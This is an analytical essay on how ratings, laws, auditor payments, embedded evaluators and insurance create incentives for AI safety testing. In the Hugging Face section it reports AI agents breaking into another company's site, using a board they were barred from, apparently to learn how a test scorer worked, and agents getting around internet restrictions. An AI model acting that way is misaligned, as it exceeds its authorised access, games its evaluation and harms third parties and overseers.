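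Common Sense Media, a non-profit known for reviewing films and games for parents, rates the risk that AI products pose to children. Its testers use a product as a young person might and look for problems such as sexual content or bad advice about mental health. In 2025, it rated Meta AI "unacceptable" and the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers "high risk". It considered ChatGPT a moderate risk and Claude, which is meant for adults, a minimal risk.

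Google disputed the Gemini rating, saying that it had safeguards for users under 18 and that the testers seemed to have referred to features unavailable to those users. It also told TechCrunch that some of Gemini's answers hadn't worked as intended and that it had added protections. This is some evidence that a rating can change a product, although it rests on Google's word. This case is the most like cars because parents have a strong reason to care and can choose another product, but it is unknown whether many did. Common Sense Media also has a partnership with OpenAI, one of the companies it rates, whereas NHTSA has no such tie with Ford.

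### What business customers will pay for

Many businesses already have reasons to pay for safety, so demand for it may not depend on a public rating. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to process 10,000 orders a month, and each serious mistake costs it $200 (the figures are invented). One such mistake per 500 orders would cost the shop $4,000 a month, while one per 1,000 would cost it $2,000. The shop should therefore be willing to pay up to $2,000 a month more for a model with the lower rate than for one with the higher rate. It would also benefit from a test that showed which models make fewer serious mistakes.

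Developers respond to this demand. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Large companies' purchasing departments ask for this sort of certificate, but it covers how a developer runs its business and is little evidence of how a model behaves. Futurum Group says companies are focusing more on reliability and security. If that continues, tests for errors, leaks and hijacked agents may become as well supplied as coding benchmarks.

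Some of these tests would also protect people other than the customer. A crumple zone can reduce injuries in both cars in a collision, and a model that resists hidden instructions from an attacker is safer for the business using it and for anyone whose data the business holds. A customer may also avoid a developer with a reputation for recklessness, even if the danger is to somebody else.

But the overlap is partial. The shop would pay nothing extra for safeguards against biological weapons, and a drug company might pay less for a model if those safeguards blocked ordinary research. Better information about reliability wouldn't change this, just as better scores for protecting occupants did little for pedestrians.

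In 2009, Euro NCAP replaced its separate star ratings with a single overall rating, and a car could no longer earn five stars without a reasonable score for protecting pedestrians. Buyers who wanted a five-star car for their own safety then gave manufacturers a reason to protect people outside the car too. An AI rating could similarly deny its top grade to any model with weak safeguards against serious misuse. This would only work if developers wanted the grade, and no AI rating has yet been shown to increase their sales as a Top Safety Pick does for carmakers.

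## Laws, incidents and insurance that make testing pay

Customers will pay for tests of faults that hurt them, but rarely for tests that protect other people. Laws, accidents, public promises and insurance can each give developers another reason to pay for testing. Laws and promises mostly reward developers for running tests and publishing the results. Compulsory insurance is the most likely to fund new tests and their upkeep, but it is still only a proposal for AI.

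### What the laws require

The European Union, California and New York all have laws on the most advanced AI models. These laws differ most in their rules on outside testing and the size of their penalties.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
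| Evaluation | Developers must test models that pose systemic risk, including by attacking them | Developers must follow their own published plan for assessing catastrophic risk | Similar to California |
| Publication | A report to the regulator, and a public summary where needed | The plan, and a summary of results with each new model | Similar to California |
| Outside testing | The code asks for independent evaluators, with exceptions | Not required, but developers must disclose how far outsiders took part | Not required |
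| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the European code, a developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one already assessed. A shortage of evaluators can also excuse the developer, if it has searched and found nobody qualified.

California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The maximum European fine, 3 per cent of a year's revenue, would be about $2 billion at the same rate. A $5 million test costs more than a single Californian fine, but it could pay for itself by cutting the chance of the maximum European fine by a quarter of a percentage point. Bad publicity or a court order could cost a developer more than the Californian fine.

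None of the three laws requires every developer to hire an outside auditor. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering yearly third-party audits. New York later left them out of its final law.

Congress may limit the duties states can place on AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from adding new ones in three areas, including third-party audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors released an outline in November, but not the full text. Under the outline, stricter state laws would survive. States can also change their own laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May with a version that, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency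 Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), removes "many important safety and testing requirements". A company considering a year of work on a test for regulated developers has to guess whether the law will still require testing when the product is ready to sell.

The industry's main objection is cost. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules could burden smaller businesses most, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Testing does cost small firms proportionally more. A $5 million test would take 5% of the revenue of a developer with sales of $100 million, but 0.01% for one with sales of $50 billion. The objection is weaker against current American laws, since California's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models.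 It would matter more if legislators extended compulsory audits to all developers. However, if small developers are exempt, one of them could still release a dangerous model.

### Whether a duty to test produces better tests

Requiring developers to use outside testers creates customers for tests. Suppose five developers each needed an independent test for biological risk (the figures are invented). A testing firm could build one for $5 million, charge each developer $1.5 million and make a profit of $2.5 million. The firm would also have a reason to maintain the test, because it could sell the test again whenever a developer released a new model.

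This works only if a poor test doesn't also satisfy the law. California lets developers choose their own methods, so a developer can comply by using an old multiple-choice test if that is what its plan promises. The European code calls for state-of-the-art methods, so a better test can raise the standard that every signatory has to meet. That should help good tests spread, but it may also discourage developers from building them, because a harder test would raise their own costs.

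Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They recommend that audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A developer that wanted a valid audit would then have to keep paying for tests as its models changed. They also want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, which would give developers a commercial reason for audits in addition to the legal one.

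### Paying auditors to look carefully

A government that can't tell a good audit from a bad one might offer auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows how this could backfire. In the paper's model, each auditor decides whether to invest in good methods. AI companies see that choice, then decide whether to develop their systems safely.

Suppose a careless auditor breaks even and catches nobody, while a careful one catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses one unit of money because good methods cost more than companies will pay. The government offers a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught. If companies behave safely whenever they face a careful auditor, that auditor has nobody to catch and still loses one unit. Auditors learn to stop investing in good methods, and companies go back to cutting corners.

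Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back if it fails to catch an unsafe company. With the same payment of 1.2 units, the careful auditor deters unsafe behaviour, keeps the money and ends up 0.2 units ahead. The careless auditor loses the payment and ends up with nothing. If companies behave safely only for careful auditors, good methods pay when

payment > extra cost of good methods / (1 − p²)

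where p is the chance that a careless auditor catches an unsafe company. If p is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost. If p is one half, it has to be a third larger than that cost. This arrangement rewards auditors for building and maintaining good tests, because one that lets its methods go out of date risks having to return the money.

However, the government has to find out about the failures. If only one in ten came to light, a careless auditor would keep its payment nine times out of ten, and the payment would have to exceed ten times the extra cost of good methods to make careful auditing worthwhile. Catastrophes are rare, so an auditor could miss serious faults for years without anyone noticing. Incident reports help, and California and New York both require developers to file them. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and California normally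 gives them 15 days.

Bova et al. offer a theory rather than evidence from real audits. Their main simulations have 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The benefits are weaker with about ten companies, which is closer to the number that build the most advanced models. The 1.2-unit payment also doesn't reward careful auditing if companies cut corners regardless of who audits them. A larger payment would fix that, but it could encourage auditors to slow down companies whose products carry little risk.

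Governments could get a similar effect without paying auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of public companies. The non-profit could revoke the accreditation of an auditor that missed obvious faults, and that auditor would then lose its future income.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could hack. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had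 probably carried it out.

At first, the break-in and similar incidents led to less testing. OpenAI paused training intended for deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic found that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused both training and evaluations in which its most capable models used tools.

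These pauses were probably sensible, but they show that a test can cause harm. If a hacking test has a 1% chance of an escape that costs the developer $100 million (invented figures), that risk adds $1 million to the expected cost of the test. Better isolation and monitoring lower the risk but also cost money. Small testing firms may not be able to afford the safeguards or the damages, so incidents could push the riskiest tests into large companies and government institutes.

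There is still a good argument that the incidents raised the commercial return to safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October after internal tests found that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. A developer that can't safely release a model loses sales, so a test that helps engineers find and repair the fault sooner is worth paying for.

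Legal pressure also grew. California sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and a White House task force is considering how existing liability law applies to them, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Neither federal effort has yet produced a penalty that would show how much unsafe behaviour costs.

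The new incentives mostly favour tests for the kind of failure that has just happened. Developers now have strong reasons to find out whether their agents will escape from a test or attack another company, but they have gained much less reason to test whether their models would help somebody build a biological weapon. The incidents also strengthened Apollo Research's case for testing during training. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that a test of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo would gain work from earlier testing, but the timing of the break-in supports its point.

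### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. Anthropic immediately committed to doing so, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. The pledges could give evaluators access that no ordinary contract had provided, though each company would still choose its own evaluators.

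Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. It announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to the removals.

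Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level will receive less information but will also be able to publish without approval. Those at the lowest level will do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio started at the lowest level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. This means that testing for dangerous capabilities, which customers do the least to encourage, began with the weakest publication rights.

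OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice if a model tried. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, so its work could lead to better tests as well as more test runs.

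The publication terms are better than those of many earlier contracts, but they have limits. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

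SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that even full access would be enough. METR's staff have social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares an office building with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic's terms, published a month later, answer part of this criticism by giving METR the right to publish without approval. METR can now embarrass Anthropic, even though it can't give the company orders.

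The White House accord is a wider but vaguer commitment. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to four layers of checks: controls on how models behave, an internal team to verify those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the results. The accord is a single page and has no formal means of enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

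The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each company aims to have its board committee review compliance. The accord should therefore lead the companies to pay for more testing fairly soon, but it gives each one a reason to hire whichever auditor is cheapest or easiest to satisfy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Stricter rules could bring business to Desai's firm, which sells AI assurance, but Brundage and colleagues identify the same gap.

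These promises reward running tests, and METR's and Apollo's terms make the public more likely to see the results. But they do little to keep evaluations up to date. An evaluator who spends four months inside a company can learn a lot, but has no guarantee of repeating the work on the next model.

### An insurer that pays for research

Trout proposes compulsory insurance as a way to solve the problem that rivals benefit from a test without paying for it. In the earlier worked example, even a fully liable developer would refuse a $15 million test, because most of the savings would go to its rivals. An insurer that covered all five developers would receive those savings itself, because it would pay fewer claims.

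Trout therefore wants the law to push all the leading developers towards a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers would own. By making developers join, the government would in effect make them share the cost of safety research. Trout lists dangerous-capability evaluations among the research likely to benefit. The insurer could also make tests a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with certain security measures. It would have reason to maintain those tests, since old results would help little in pricing next year's policy.

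The proposal depends on several conditions:

- The law should cover only a few developers at the frontier and a short list of catastrophic risks. A broad requirement would spread insurers' attention over many small claims.
- Each policy should cover at least about $2 billion, without excluding events such as biological attacks.
- Developers shouldn't be able to use a "pure captive", an insurance company that they own and that insures nobody else. A captive would let a rich developer meet the requirement without sharing the cost of research.
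- The insurer should have a high rating for financial strength, so that it has less freedom to charge too little for the risk.

Whether an insurer would fund a safety test depends heavily on the policy's limit. Suppose a $15 million test lowers the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. With a $2 billion limit, the insurer would save $20 million in claims on average, so it would fund the test. With a $100 million limit, it would save only $1 million, so it wouldn't fund the test even if it cost $5 million.

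Insurers are unlikely to offer such large policies unprompted. Trout's conversations with them suggest that a few might cover several hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Trout proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't.

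Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators created an institute that inspects plants and reports on their safety. Their mutual insurer requires them to belong to the institute and uses its inspections when setting premiums. But the liability insurance that operators already had, from an ordinary insurer, did not prevent the accident. Trout takes this as a sign that mutual insurers work better, though stricter government regulation and fear of another accident may also explain why safety improved afterwards.

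Whether an insurer gains from better tests also depends on the type of liability. If its customers are strictly liable, it gains from tests that prevent harm. Under negligence, however, courts often judge a company against normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could then limit claims by keeping normal practice undemanding, and a better test might only raise the standard its customers had to meet. Trout therefore prefers strict liability.

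The hardest objection is that nobody knows how to price a catastrophe caused by AI. Trout replies that insurers can base premiums on rough measures, such as the size of a developer's operations, and has found that insurers often cope with risks they have recognised. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers did fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, whereas many property insurers lost heavily because they hadn't realised they were exposed. Similarly, an AI insurer might pay for good tests of biological and cyber risks but not test for dangers nobody had thought of. Trout suggests requiring insurers to search systematically for new threats, but they would still have little commercial reason to publish what they found.
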